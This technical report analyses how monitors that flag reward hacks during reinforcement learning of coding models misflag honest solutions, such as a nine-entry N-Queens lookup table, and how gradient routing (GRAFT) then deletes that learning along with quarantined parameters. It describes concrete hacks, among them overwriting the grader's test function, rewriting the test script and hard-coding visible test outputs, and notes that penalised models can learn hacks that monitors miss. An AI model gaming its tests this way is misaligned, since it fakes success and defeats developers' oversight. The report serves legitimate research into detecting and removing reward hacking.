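# Honest solutions misflagged as reward hacks and lost when quarantined parameters are deleted

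## How flagged episodes are quarantined and deleted

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it heavily for programming because a computer can score the attempts by running tests. But a program can pass the tests without doing the task, and training then strengthens that behaviour too. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, is one way to address this. A classifier flags suspicious attempts, those attempts change only a set-aside part of the model, and the developers delete that part before release. Classifiers sometimes flag honest attempts by mistake, and those attempts also train the part that the developers delete.

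### Rewards, hacks and monitors

In each cycle of training on coding tasks, the model writes several attempts at a programming problem. A grader runs each program against test cases and assigns a reward, for example 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. An attempt and its reward together form an episode. The training algorithm calculates each episode's advantage by subtracting a baseline, taken from the group of episodes for the same problem, from its reward. Training makes episodes with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. It does this by adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model), using the gradient to determine the direction and size of each adjustment. In ordinary training, every episode with a non-zero advantage adjusts every trainable parameter.

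A reward hack is an episode that earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, gave coding agents a directory containing the problem, a solution template, some test cases and the testing script, all of which they could edit. An agent could write the expected outputs into its solution, have the solution read them from the test file at run time, or rewrite the script. The coding benchmark in the 2026 forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* has a cruder flaw that lets the model overwrite the grader's `run_tests()` function by defining its own.

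A monitor is a classifier that examines episodes during training and flags suspected hacks. It may be a fixed rule (such as checking whether the test file changed), a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations) or a second language model acting as a judge. Developers usually either subtract a penalty from a flagged episode's reward or screen the episode out so that its reward contributes nothing to the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers both methods and sets its probe's threshold at a 5% false-positive rate.

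The false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of hacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are hacks, and unlike the other two, it depends on how common hacking is. If 100 of 1,000 episodes are hacks, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 80 hacks and 45 honest episodes. Its precision is then 64%, so more than a third of the episodes it flags are honest, even though it flags only 5% of honest episodes.

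### A table of nine numbers

Some honest programs look much more like hacks than others. Doocs' *52. N-Queens II* reproduces an exercise from the programming site LeetCode, which is to count the ways to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no two attack each other. The usual solution is a backtracking search, which places queens row by row and abandons any arrangement that produces a conflict. But the problem statement limits n to whole numbers from 1 to 9, so a model can run the search for all nine values while it works and submit the answers instead of the search. Human programmers do this too. The first solution in Halfrost's *0052. N Queens I I* is a lookup table, with a remark that it answers in constant time.

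Compare that table with a real hack of the same exercise, one that covers only the two worked examples in the statement:

```python
# Honest: correct for every input the statement allows
def total_n_queens(n):
    return [1, 0, 0, 2, 10, 4, 40, 92, 352][n - 1]

# Hack: correct for the two visible examples only
def total_n_queens(n):
    return {4: 2, 1: 1}[n]
```

The first program passes every hidden test that respects the bound, while the second crashes on seven of the nine allowed inputs. Neither contains an algorithm, so a monitor that looks at the structure of the code would have difficulty telling them apart.

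Whether the honest table counts as a hack depends on which definition the monitor applies. Gabor and colleagues define hard-coding as handling test cases in a way that gives no general solution to the problem. The table's nine numbers are a general solution, since the problem has only nine cases. Their prompt for a language model judge is less clear, because it lists hard-coded outputs for known test inputs as true reward hacking but pre-computed answers for recognised input patterns as a shortcut that may be a valid optimisation. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts as a hack any lookup that returns a canned value instead of computing a solution. Read literally, that includes the honest table. The rule is sensible for catching agents that fake their way past defective tests on hard problems, which was Gomez's purpose, but it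 has no exception for a problem small enough to tabulate.

People disagree here as well. A commenter on a similar queens puzzle hosted by MathWorks thought that lookup tables could get through because of how the site had configured its test suite, and floated a string parser as a check. That complaint concerns a table that works because the tests are narrow. The nine-number table works because the task is narrow, and it would survive any change to the tests that kept within the statement. Someone might still object that the exercise exists to make people write a search. For a student that is fair. For a model in training, the statement is the specification, and the table meets it without using anything about how the grader works. So the episode is honest, in the sense that matters for reward hacking, and also quite likely to look dishonest. (It is an illustration, not a recorded incident.)

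### Where gradient routing came from

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique as a small change to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the error through the network. For each training example they attach a weight α to each connection and multiply the gradient by it on the way back. If a unit v feeds into several units u, then:

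routed gradient at v = sum over u of [ α(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v ]

When α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. When α is 0 on a connection, no learning signal from that example passes back through it. The forward pass, in which the network computes its output, is unchanged, so a masked part of the network still helps to produce the answer.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a three-step method for removing a capability from a model. In one demonstration, researchers used it to train a 28-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, aiming to make the model bad at stories about forests.

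1. **Expand.** They added new neurons to certain layers.
2. **Route.** On selected words in stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, in some cases to below zero, so that the new neurons took up most of the learning. All other stories trained the network as normal.
3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then trained very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage that the deletion had done.

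The same paper contains the first use of the technique in reinforcement learning, a small experiment in which an agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The supervisor could see which one it reached in only some episodes. Episodes with a visible outcome updated only the module assigned to that outcome, while the rest updated the network normally. After training, the researchers switched on only the diamond module. Anthropic later built on the technique for pretraining language models. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, uses one training run to approximate several models trained on differently filtered data.

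### GRAFT, step by step

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking in language models, using a method called Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT). GRAFT leaves the monitor's output out of the reward because a model that loses reward when caught can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses.

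**The adapters.** GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two small branches of equal size, called adapters, alongside the feed-forward part of every layer. Each adapter adds its output to the layer's own, and both start with no effect. Ward and colleagues name them RETAIN and FORGET. The trainable parameters kept for deployment are the retained parameters, and those deleted beforehand are the quarantine parameters, a term the forum post on steering vectors also uses. For Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 28.3 million parameters, and the two together come to about 0.7% of the base model.

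Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA, a common adapter design that adds a low-rank correction to an existing weight matrix, but it separated the behaviours less well. They explain that two LoRA corrections to the same matrix add together, so an unflagged episode pushes both in much the same direction and they become more alike. Separate branches with their own hidden neurons avoid this.

**Sampling.** Both adapters, including the quarantined one, are active while the model writes its attempts during training, so it can keep hacking throughout. The monitor's decision does not change the grader's reward.

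**Routing.** The monitor sorts the finished episodes. An unflagged episode updates both adapters, including when it is a hack that the monitor missed. A flagged episode updates only the quarantine adapter, at double strength. (The flags also enter the advantage calculation, since the group baseline leaves flagged episodes out.)

The doubling keeps the monitor from indirectly becoming a reward signal. With two adapters of equal size, blocking one removes on average half of an episode's update to the model. Flagged behaviour would then grow more slowly than unflagged behaviour, much as if it had earned less reward. Doubling the update to the open adapter restores the total. Adam, the standard optimiser, would cancel this change in scale because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size. GRAFT therefore computes that estimate from the gradients as they would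 have been without routing.

**Anchor updates.** GRAFT also trains the model as it will be deployed, with the quarantine switched off, which the steps described so far do not do. In these anchor episodes, only the retained adapter is active and learns. For Qwen3-8B, the episodes came from a separate set of LeetCode problems that could not be hacked, with 64 anchor episodes for every 1,024 ordinary ones. Ward and colleagues had no suitable separate environment for their experiments with a much smaller model, so they drew the anchor episodes from the same hackable tasks and subtracted a penalty whenever the monitor raised a flag. In that version the monitor's flags do affect the reward, but only for the deployed configuration.

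**Ablation.** At the end the developers delete the quarantine adapter. The deployed model is the frozen base plus the retained adapter.

| Kind of episode | Adapters active | Update to retained parameters | Update to quarantine parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged | Both | None | Double |
| Anchor | Retained only | Normal | None |

In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, ablation took the rate of hacking to nearly zero.

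### Absorption

That result is puzzling because the monitor in the main experiment recognised only one of three kinds of hack. If the other two kinds had taken hold, they would have gone unflagged, earned full reward and updated the retained parameters along with the rest. Routing on partial labels would therefore be expected to let some hacking into the retained parameters.

Cloud and colleagues had met the same puzzle in 2024 and proposed an explanation, which they named absorption. It runs in three steps:

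1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region builds features there that are useful for a broader class of examples.
2. Those features stay active in the forward pass, so they also contribute to the model's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and they reduce the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

The idea came from several experiments in which routing affected more than the labeled data. In one, researchers routed the single word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal state. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed. In another, they routed twenty virology-related words, deleted the region, and then trained the model a little more to see what it would recover. Excluding the twenty words, the model's error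 on virology text stayed 0.171 above its old level, compared with 0.032 on general web text.

A reader commenting on the group's forum post, *Gradient Routing*, pointed out that this comparison was not quite fair, because the retraining had used many distinct examples of general text and only two of virology. When the researchers reran it with the same retraining data for both, the effect was smaller but still present, with virology about 0.1 above its old level and general text almost fully recovered. Absorption did not appear in DEMix, an older design in which only one specialised module per layer runs at a time. This is consistent with the second step, since a module that does not run in the forward pass cannot reduce the other modules' error.

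How much absorption contributes to GRAFT is less clear. Ward and colleagues list it as one of three possible mechanisms and describe their evidence for it as weak. Earlier work on absorption reported that gradient sizes differed clearly between the two sets of parameters, but Ward and colleagues did not find such a strong separation between the two adapters in exploratory runs on toy tasks.

If absorption works, it works on any example the monitor sends to the quarantine, good or bad. Suppose the model answers the queens problem with its table of nine numbers and passes every test, but the monitor flags the episode as hard-coding. Both adapters helped write the program, but only the quarantine adapter learns from it, and the developers then delete that adapter. The deployed model may therefore lose the table solution.

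## What one flagged honest episode does to the model

The direct damage from one false positive can be worked out on paper because GRAFT's update rule is short. The knock-on effects are harder to predict because they depend on how the two adapters influence each other over many later episodes, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

### The advantage formula

GRAFT modifies GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this kind of training. Ward and colleagues compute an episode's advantage like this:

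advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group's unflagged episodes) ÷ (standard deviation of all the group's rewards + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the monitor flags the whole group, the mean covers every episode in it.

The advantage then multiplies a gradient that would make the text of that attempt more likely, and each adapter adds up these products with its own coefficients:

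retained update = 1 × unflagged episodes + 0 × flagged episodes + 1 × anchor episodes

quarantine update = 1 × unflagged episodes + 2 × flagged episodes

Ward and colleagues exclude flagged episodes from the mean reward, which serves as the baseline, but include them in the standard deviation. Flagged episodes tend to have high rewards, so including them in the mean would put the remaining episodes below the baseline on average, and the retained parameters would receive more negative updates than positive ones. Ward and colleagues found that this hurt stable performance in the deployed configuration.

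### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the queens problem. Three are buggy searches that fail, and three are correct searches. The seventh is the honest table of nine numbers, which passes, and the eighth rewrites the testing script so that any program passes. The monitor flags the last two.

- Rewards: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (table), 1 (hack)
- Mean of the six unflagged rewards: 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5
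- Standard deviation of all eight: √(5/8 × 3/8) ≈ 0.484
- Advantage of every pass, flagged or not: (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.03
- Advantage of every failure: (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −1.03

For the retained parameters, the coefficients sum to 3 × 1.03 − 3 × 1.03 + 0 × (1.03 + 1.03) = 0. They receive three pushes towards correct searches, three pushes away from buggy ones, and nothing about the table. For the quarantine parameters the last term is 2 × (1.03 + 1.03) ≈ 4.13, and half of that comes from the table. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version makes them slightly smaller and changes no signs.)

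The table and the hack have the same numbers throughout, so once the monitor has flagged both, the update is the same for the honest episode as for the dishonest one.

If the monitor had flagged only the hack, the baseline would have been 4/7 and the table would have had an advantage of about +0.89, applied once to each adapter. Because of the mistake, the retained parameters miss an update towards the table with a weight of 0.89. The mistake also changes the other episodes' advantages. Each correct search goes from +0.89 to +1.03 because the baseline no longer includes the table's pass. A false positive on an unusual method therefore slightly strengthens the training on the usual one.

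GRAFT's adjustment to Adam also keeps the optimiser from making up the difference later.

### The same mistake under filtering and penalties

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* specifies the two usual alternatives to routing, a filter and a penalty. The filter, called screening, excludes flagged episodes from both the mean and the standard deviation and sets their policy-gradient loss to zero. The penalty subtracts 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. Ward and colleagues chose among penalties of 2, 5 and 10 for the comparison runs in their toy environments, where a fully correct answer earned 1.

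Here is the same group of eight under each treatment:

| Treatment of flagged episodes | Baseline | Standard deviation | Correct search | Buggy search | Honest table | Table's push on the deployed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Routing | 0.5 | 0.484 | +1.03 | −1.03 | +1.03 | 0 |
| Filtering | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Dropped | 0 |
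| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.433 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.125 | 0.781 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 | −1.44 |
| Penalty of 5 | −0.625 | 1.996 | +0.81 | +0.31 | −1.69 | −1.69 |

With a penalty of 2, the two flagged episodes have rewards of −1. The baseline drops to (3 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.125, and the table's advantage is (−1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.781 ≈ −1.44. A buggy search gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.781 ≈ −0.16. So training pushes the model away from a correct program nine times as hard as from a broken one. With a penalty of 5, the baseline is negative, so training reinforces the broken programs.

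For this group, routing keeps the model from learning the method, while a large penalty trains the model against it. If every flagged attempt passed and a correct solution is worth 1, the flagged advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds the share of unflagged attempts that failed. Half of them failed here, so a penalty of 0.5 gives an advantage of exactly zero. On a hard problem where six of seven unflagged attempts fail, a flagged honest pass would keep a positive advantage under any penalty below about 0.86. On an easy problem that every unflagged attempt solves, even a very small penalty trains the model against the flagged solution.

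Penalties can also affect honest episodes that the monitor never flags. The same paper tests a progressive penalty, proportional to the monitor's score, so an honest program that looks mildly suspicious loses some reward even if its score is below the flagging threshold. Routing and screening don't do this, because both act only on flagged episodes.

In this one update, routing and filtering have almost the same effect on the deployed parameters. One small difference is that screening keeps a KL term, with a weight of 0.001, which pulls the model's output probabilities back towards those of the original model. GRAFT's mask blocks the whole gradient of a flagged episode, including any such term. Routing differs mainly in its quarantine adapter, which still learns the table and still takes part in every ordinary attempt.

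A monitor can also flag an honest attempt that failed. Routing then doubles the attempt's advantage of −1.03 and applies it only to the quarantine parameters. The retained parameters aren't trained against the mistake, so the deployed model may keep making it.

### Whether a zero is neutral

The deployed model can use the table less often than before training even if the table's update is zero. Suppose a simplified model holds one score per method and turns the scores into probabilities. The unflagged advantages in a GRAFT group sum to zero, so the retained update leaves the table's score unchanged. But the probabilities must add up to one, so a rise in the correct search's score can still reduce the table's share of attempts. If training raises that score by 1 and lowers the buggy search's score by 1, the table's share falls from 12.5% to about 8.9%.

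A real network has no separate score for each method, and learning to write better searches might make it use the table more or less often. But one of Ward and colleagues' results fits the simple picture. In their main experiment's arithmetic game, the starting model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. After GRAFT without anchor updates, the deployed model hacked on 0.4%, averaged over three runs, although that training included no penalty for hacking. Its rate of solving the task rose from about 60% to 78% over the same training. An honest method that the monitor always flags would probably also fall below its original frequency, though this is inferred from hacks and may not hold for honest methods.

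Some of this decline would happen without a monitor. In the unmonitored version of the group, the three correct searches together supply a push of 2.32, compared with 0.77 for the single table. Reinforcement learning tends to favour whichever successful method the model already uses most, so when a deployed model lacks an unusual method, the monitor is not always the cause.

### When the unusual method is the only one that works

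The harm from a false positive depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose all five searches fail, and the other three attempts are honest tables that pass but are flagged by the monitor. The unflagged baseline is 0, so every failed search has an advantage of zero. Each table has an advantage of +2.07, which the quarantine parameters receive twice. The retained parameters get no update from any of the eight attempts, so they are not trained toward the table or away from the searches.

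Without a monitor, each table would have had an advantage of +1.29 and each failed search −0.77. A penalty of 2 exactly reverses the signs, to −1.29 and +0.77, so the model would learn to write the failed searches. Routing is much safer here, but it still wastes the whole group on the kind of problem where an unusual solution is most valuable.

Ward and colleagues point out a related loss when only one episode in a group is unflagged. The baseline is then that episode's own reward, so its advantage is zero whether it passed or failed. More generally, the baseline for an unflagged episode includes its own reward. This multiplies its advantage by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of unflagged episodes, compared with using a baseline built only from the other unflagged episodes. In the first example, k is 6 and the advantage shrinks by a sixth, while with two unflagged episodes it shrinks by half.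 Flagged episodes' advantages don't shrink this way because the baseline never includes their rewards. As a monitor flags more of a group, the retained parameters therefore learn less even from the episodes it doesn't flag.

Screening has the same weakness. When the filter removes many attempts, more groups have no differences in reward for the model to learn from, and the effective batch shrinks.

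### Effects on later episodes

Ward and colleagues proposed three mechanisms by which GRAFT might limit undetected hacks: preempted exploration, inoculation and absorption. They did not discuss honest methods there, so applying the mechanisms to the table is inference. All three would start with the doubled push of about +2.07 that one flagged table gives the quarantine adapter. That adapter is active whenever the model writes an ordinary attempt, so the model will write more tables during training.

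**Preempted exploration.** A model that already earns full reward from a detected hack has little to gain from discovering an undetected one. A flagged honest solution can likewise keep the model from exploring other honest methods. If most attempts in the group use the table, the model seldom writes a search, and the retained parameters have few searches to learn from. The damage comes from this scarcity. By the formula, successful flagged attempts don't lower the advantage of an unflagged search, because the baseline excludes their rewards.

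Ward and colleagues saw real hacks displace honest work in this way in one version of a toy sorting task. The hack was to repeat the list unsorted, which earned nothing on some prompts. Only a subtle feature marked those prompts, so the model repeated the list everywhere and never produced enough sorted lists for training to reinforce. GRAFT could not help because it does not change the reward. A flagged honest method would do less harm during training because it solves the problem. The harm would appear after the developers delete the quarantine adapter, when the deployed model has neither the table nor much practice with the search.

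**Inoculation.** Monitors are inconsistent, so some later tables will go unflagged and update both adapters. The earlier flag may make these updates smaller. When a model picks an option with probability p, the gradient that reinforces the choice is proportional to 1 − p. If the quarantine adapter has already raised the table's probability from 0.125 to 0.95, an unflagged table produces less than a sixth of the gradient it would have before.

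However, a more likely method also turns up more often, so more examples of it get past the monitor. Frequency multiplied by push is roughly p(1 − p), which is about 0.11 at the original probability, 0.25 when p is one half, and 0.05 when p is 0.95. A moderate rise in the table's frequency could therefore give the retained parameters more training on it overall. The effect becomes harmful only when the model uses the method almost every time. This doesn't help a method that the monitor always flags, because it has no unflagged examples.

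The closest experimental evidence comes from supervised training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on an unwanted trait alone, then froze it and left it attached while a second adapter learned from data showing both the unwanted trait and a desired one. They then discarded the first adapter. Because it had already produced the unwanted trait during training, the second adapter had less pressure to learn it. Across nine setups, the plain version of this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the desired trait than two rival methods, which bring out the unwanted trait with a prompt or a steering vector. The confidence intervals were wide. A frozen adapter trained on an irrelevant trait also reduced both traits somewhat, while one with random weights made little difference, so the method can suppress traits that the discarded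 adapter was not trained on.

One of their setups is close to the false-positive problem. They wanted an inoculation adapter that carried only sycophancy, but the base model followed instructions unreliably, and they explain that the adapter would also have learned instruction-following from the training examples. To prevent this, they first gave the model a separate, temporary adapter for that skill. They do not report what happened without this precaution. GRAFT has no comparable step for honest skills that the monitor mistakenly sends to the quarantine.

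Research on prompts suggests that removing the quarantine adapter could weaken even honest methods that the monitor never flags. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that when a fixed prompt is present only during training, the model can come to express learned traits only when that prompt is there, which can weaken the trait developers wanted to keep. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, likewise describes desired traits weakening under ordinary prompts when every training example carries the same inoculation prompt. The adapter is also present in every ordinary episode and absent at deployment, so if it behaves like a fixed prompt, honest methods could come to depend on it. The comparison may not hold, though, because an adapter is not a prompt.

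Under **absorption**, the update from an unflagged table is as large as ever, but less of it reaches the retained parameters. This could happen in GRAFT's adapters because the gradient on each output weight is proportional to the activity of the hidden neuron behind it. If the quarantine adapter already has neurons that respond to a small limit on the input, and the retained adapter has none, an unflagged table mostly strengthens those neurons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports gradient sizes that fit this account, though Ward and colleagues did not see the same clear separation.

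In the older experiment on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that performance on the stories they wanted to keep fell in proportion to the amount of data they routed. The labels there were correct, so mistaken flags cannot explain the loss. But the result suggests that a model loses more ordinary ability when more data is routed, and every false positive adds to the amount routed.

An outside observer would find it hard to tell inoculation from absorption, since both leave the retained parameters with less of the method than one would expect from the number of unflagged examples. In Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment, GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter, which suggests that inoculation from a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation.

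### What could preserve the method

To fill in the table, the model has to run a correct search, and the three unflagged passes in the example train the retained parameters to write one. Those passes don't train the model to notice that n stops at nine and submit the answers instead of the search. So the deployed model may still be able to write the table when a user asks for one, but think of it less often. A method that shares little with any unflagged solution wouldn't have this protection.

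Deleting the quarantine can also remove some shared skills, because unflagged episodes train both adapters. Some of what the model learns about searching ends up in the quarantine adapter and is lost with it. Ward and colleagues give this as a possible reason why GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the intended task. Their tests of the trained model on other coding problems, using five kinds of prompt that differed more from those in training, are consistent with this. On four of the five, the quarantine adapter added almost no hacking, yet removing it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

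Anchor updates offer more direct protection. The quarantine adapter is off in these episodes, so it can neither inoculate the retained adapter nor absorb its updates. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, the monitor did not examine anchor episodes. If the model wrote an honest table that passed in one of them, the retained parameters would receive the full advantage, however suspicious the code looked.

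However, the retained adapter must first produce the table without the part of the model that has been trained to do so, and it needs a problem with inputs small enough to tabulate. At 16 attempts per problem, the 64 anchor episodes cover only four problems, while the 1,024 ordinary episodes cover 64. Probably few of the four anchor problems have small enough inputs. Anchor updates are therefore much more likely to preserve common programming skills than a rare trick.

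In the smaller model's experiments, flagged anchor episodes received a reward penalty of 2, so anchor updates could instead discourage an honest solution. There were 128 anchor episodes for every 512 ordinary ones. If the group of eight from the first example appeared among the anchors, the honest table would have an advantage of −1.44, and the resulting update would go entirely to the retained parameters. In that version of GRAFT, if the monitor always flags a method, ordinary episodes that use it don't affect the deployed model, and anchor episodes that use it train the deployed model to avoid it.

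## Precision, recall and which honest strategies survive

The harm from false positives over a whole run depends on how many honest episodes the monitor flags and which methods those episodes use. Precision is a poor guide to both, because it can change greatly during training even when the monitor doesn't change.

### Precision rises with the hack rate

Let h be the share of episodes that are hacks, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of all episodes, the monitor correctly flags a share h × r and wrongly flags a share (1 − h) × f, so:

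precision = h × r ÷ [h × r + (1 − h) × f]

Take a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and assume that both stay fixed. Ward and colleagues' main experiment supplies two plausible values for h. At the start, their model replaced the test function with one that always passes on 2.0% of attempts. Later in training, with both adapters active, it did so on up to 38%. (Their monitor flagged exactly this kind of hack and nothing else, so the 5% is hypothetical.)

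In a batch of 1,024 ordinary episodes, a hack rate of 2% means about 20 hacks. The monitor flags 18 of them, along with 50 honest episodes, so its precision is about 27%. At a hack rate of 38%, it flags 350 hacks and 32 honest episodes, and its precision is about 92%.

| Hack rate | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% | 82% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% |
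| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 38% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |

The odds that a flagged episode is a hack equal the odds for any episode multiplied by r ÷ f, which is 18 for this monitor. Most flagged episodes are therefore honest when there is less than one hack for every 18 honest episodes, or a hack rate below about 5.3%.

Text filters have the same problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier for hazardous biology that had 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data. More than half of what it removed was harmless, even though these figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 5%.

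Precision averaged over the run can hide this. If the hack rate is 2% for 100 steps and 38% for the next 100, overall precision is 82%, but in the first half almost three quarters of the flagged episodes are honest. These early episodes may have a disproportionate effect because they are the first to shape the quarantine adapter. If absorption works in GRAFT, which is uncertain, an adapter first trained on honest work could keep absorbing similar honest work after hacks become common.

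The retained parameters miss 5% of honest work at any hack rate, even when precision is low. Precision describes what the quarantine adapter learns from flagged episodes, so it matters mainly for indirect effects, such as inoculation and absorption.

Counting episodes also overstates how much of the quarantine's training favours honest work. Successful hacks all earn reward, while some flagged honest attempts fail. If flagged honest attempts pass as often as the unflagged ones in their group, their positive and negative advantages cancel on average. The adapter still learns which of those attempts worked, but training steadily reinforces hacks without reinforcing flagged honest work overall.

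A penalty lowers precision by making detectable hacks rarer. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the penalised model stopped replacing the test function. If detectable hacks fell to 0.1% of episodes and the false-positive rate were 5%, precision would be below 2%, and nearly every further penalty would fall on honest work. Routing reaches high precision only because it lets the detectable hack spread during training. In an environment where the model never finds a hack, every flag is a false positive.

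### Two honest methods under one false-positive rate

Suppose 90% of honest episodes use ordinary methods, and the monitor flags 2% of them. The other 10% use unusual methods, and the monitor flags 40% of those. The overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks acceptable.

Of all honest episodes, 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2% use ordinary methods and go unflagged, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% use unusual methods and go unflagged. Unusual methods make up 0.06 ÷ 0.942, or about 6.4%, of the honest work that trains the retained parameters in unflagged episodes, down from 10% of all honest episodes. They also make up 69% of the honest episodes that the monitor sends to the quarantine.

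Other monitors with the same false-positive rate would give different results:

| Flag rate, ordinary methods | Flag rate, unusual methods | Overall false-positive rate | Unusual share of unflagged honest episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 0% | 58% | 5.8% | 4.5% |

A low false-positive rate mainly protects common honest methods, which need protection least. If the overall rate is f and a method accounts for a share u of honest episodes, the method's flag rate can't exceed f ÷ u. With f at 5%, a method used in half of all honest episodes has a flag rate of at most 10%. But a method used in 5% of them or fewer could be flagged every time without pushing the overall rate above 5%. The table of nine numbers is almost certainly that rare.

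Errors can also cluster on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders and judges, describes a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. That verifier checked for correctness, not hacks, but a hack monitor with a similar error pattern would flag honest work mainly on hard problems, where honest successes are scarce.

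### Random errors and errors tied to a method

A monitor that flagged honest episodes at random would do little damage. If it flagged 5.8% of them, the retained parameters would still train on the same mixture of methods, and the run would need about 6% more episodes to provide the same amount of honest training.

Statisticians draw this distinction for mislabeled data. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes class-dependent noise as confusion between whole classes, and instance-dependent noise as errors that vary with the features of the individual example. Much of the older theory assumes the first kind. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test and concluded that the errors in a real-world dataset were unlikely to fit that assumption. They did not study code monitors,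 but a monitor reads the program before it decides, so its errors could easily depend on how the program looks.

According to the 2026 paper on label noise, the two error rates should also add up to less than 1 for every kind of example. Otherwise, the label carries no information about that kind, even if it is accurate on average. If the monitor can't tell a complete lookup table from one that covers only the visible tests, and flags both with probability q, its false-positive rate on tables is q and its miss rate is 1 − q. These add up to 1 for any q, so a flag doesn't indicate whether a table is honest. Changing the threshold only changes how many tables of both kinds the monitor flags.

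In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a grader that randomly rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. (They call a rejected correct answer a "false negative", which this report calls a false positive.) They subtract both error rates from 1 and call the result J. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. As long as J is positive, noise only slows training, so a grader with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python showed the same reversal at J = 0.

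In the model, the correct methods also compete with one another. If yᵢ is one method's share of the correct answers, then:

rate of change of yᵢ = κ × yᵢ × (yᵢ − sum of the squares of all the shares)

J appears only in κ, which sets the speed, so random errors don't affect which correct method wins. The method that was most common at the start always wins. With shares of 90% and 10%, the sum of squares is 0.82, so the ordinary method grows and the unusual one shrinks even under a perfect grader.

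Random errors affect only the speed of learning when training is long and has no other constraints. Gupta and Joshi point out that these errors also lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or when a KL term keeps the model near its starting point. In one study they review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, even though J was still positive.

Grading errors tied to a method can change what a model learns while barely changing its score. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add long decimals, using a grader with controlled errors. In one test, the grader gave no reward to correct answers that used a common marker for displayed mathematics. The models stopped using the marker and, after some delay, reached a similar final score. In a harsher test, the grader rejected every answer written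 in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both kept improving at arithmetic.

Judged by the accuracy curve alone, this was only a delay. That description is fair for a formatting marker, but it may not be for a programming method, because the method can be the thing worth learning, and benchmark problems that have an ordinary solution won't reveal its absence. Egashira and colleagues also note that if the grader rejects everything in one domain, the model can't work around the error and training on that domain can't progress. Their results come from withheld rewards, which train the model away from the rejected answers. Routing doesn't put that pressure on the retained parameters, so the experiments probably overstate how quickly a routed model would give up a method.

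### When the bias compounds

Whether a small bias grows depends on which model writes the next batch of attempts.

Under filtering, the model trained without the flagged examples also generates the next batch. A simple extension of Rad and colleagues' model assumes that the two methods pass equally often and that the unflagged advantages in each group add up to zero. In this extension, training raises each method's score in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the share of its episodes that the monitor leaves unflagged.

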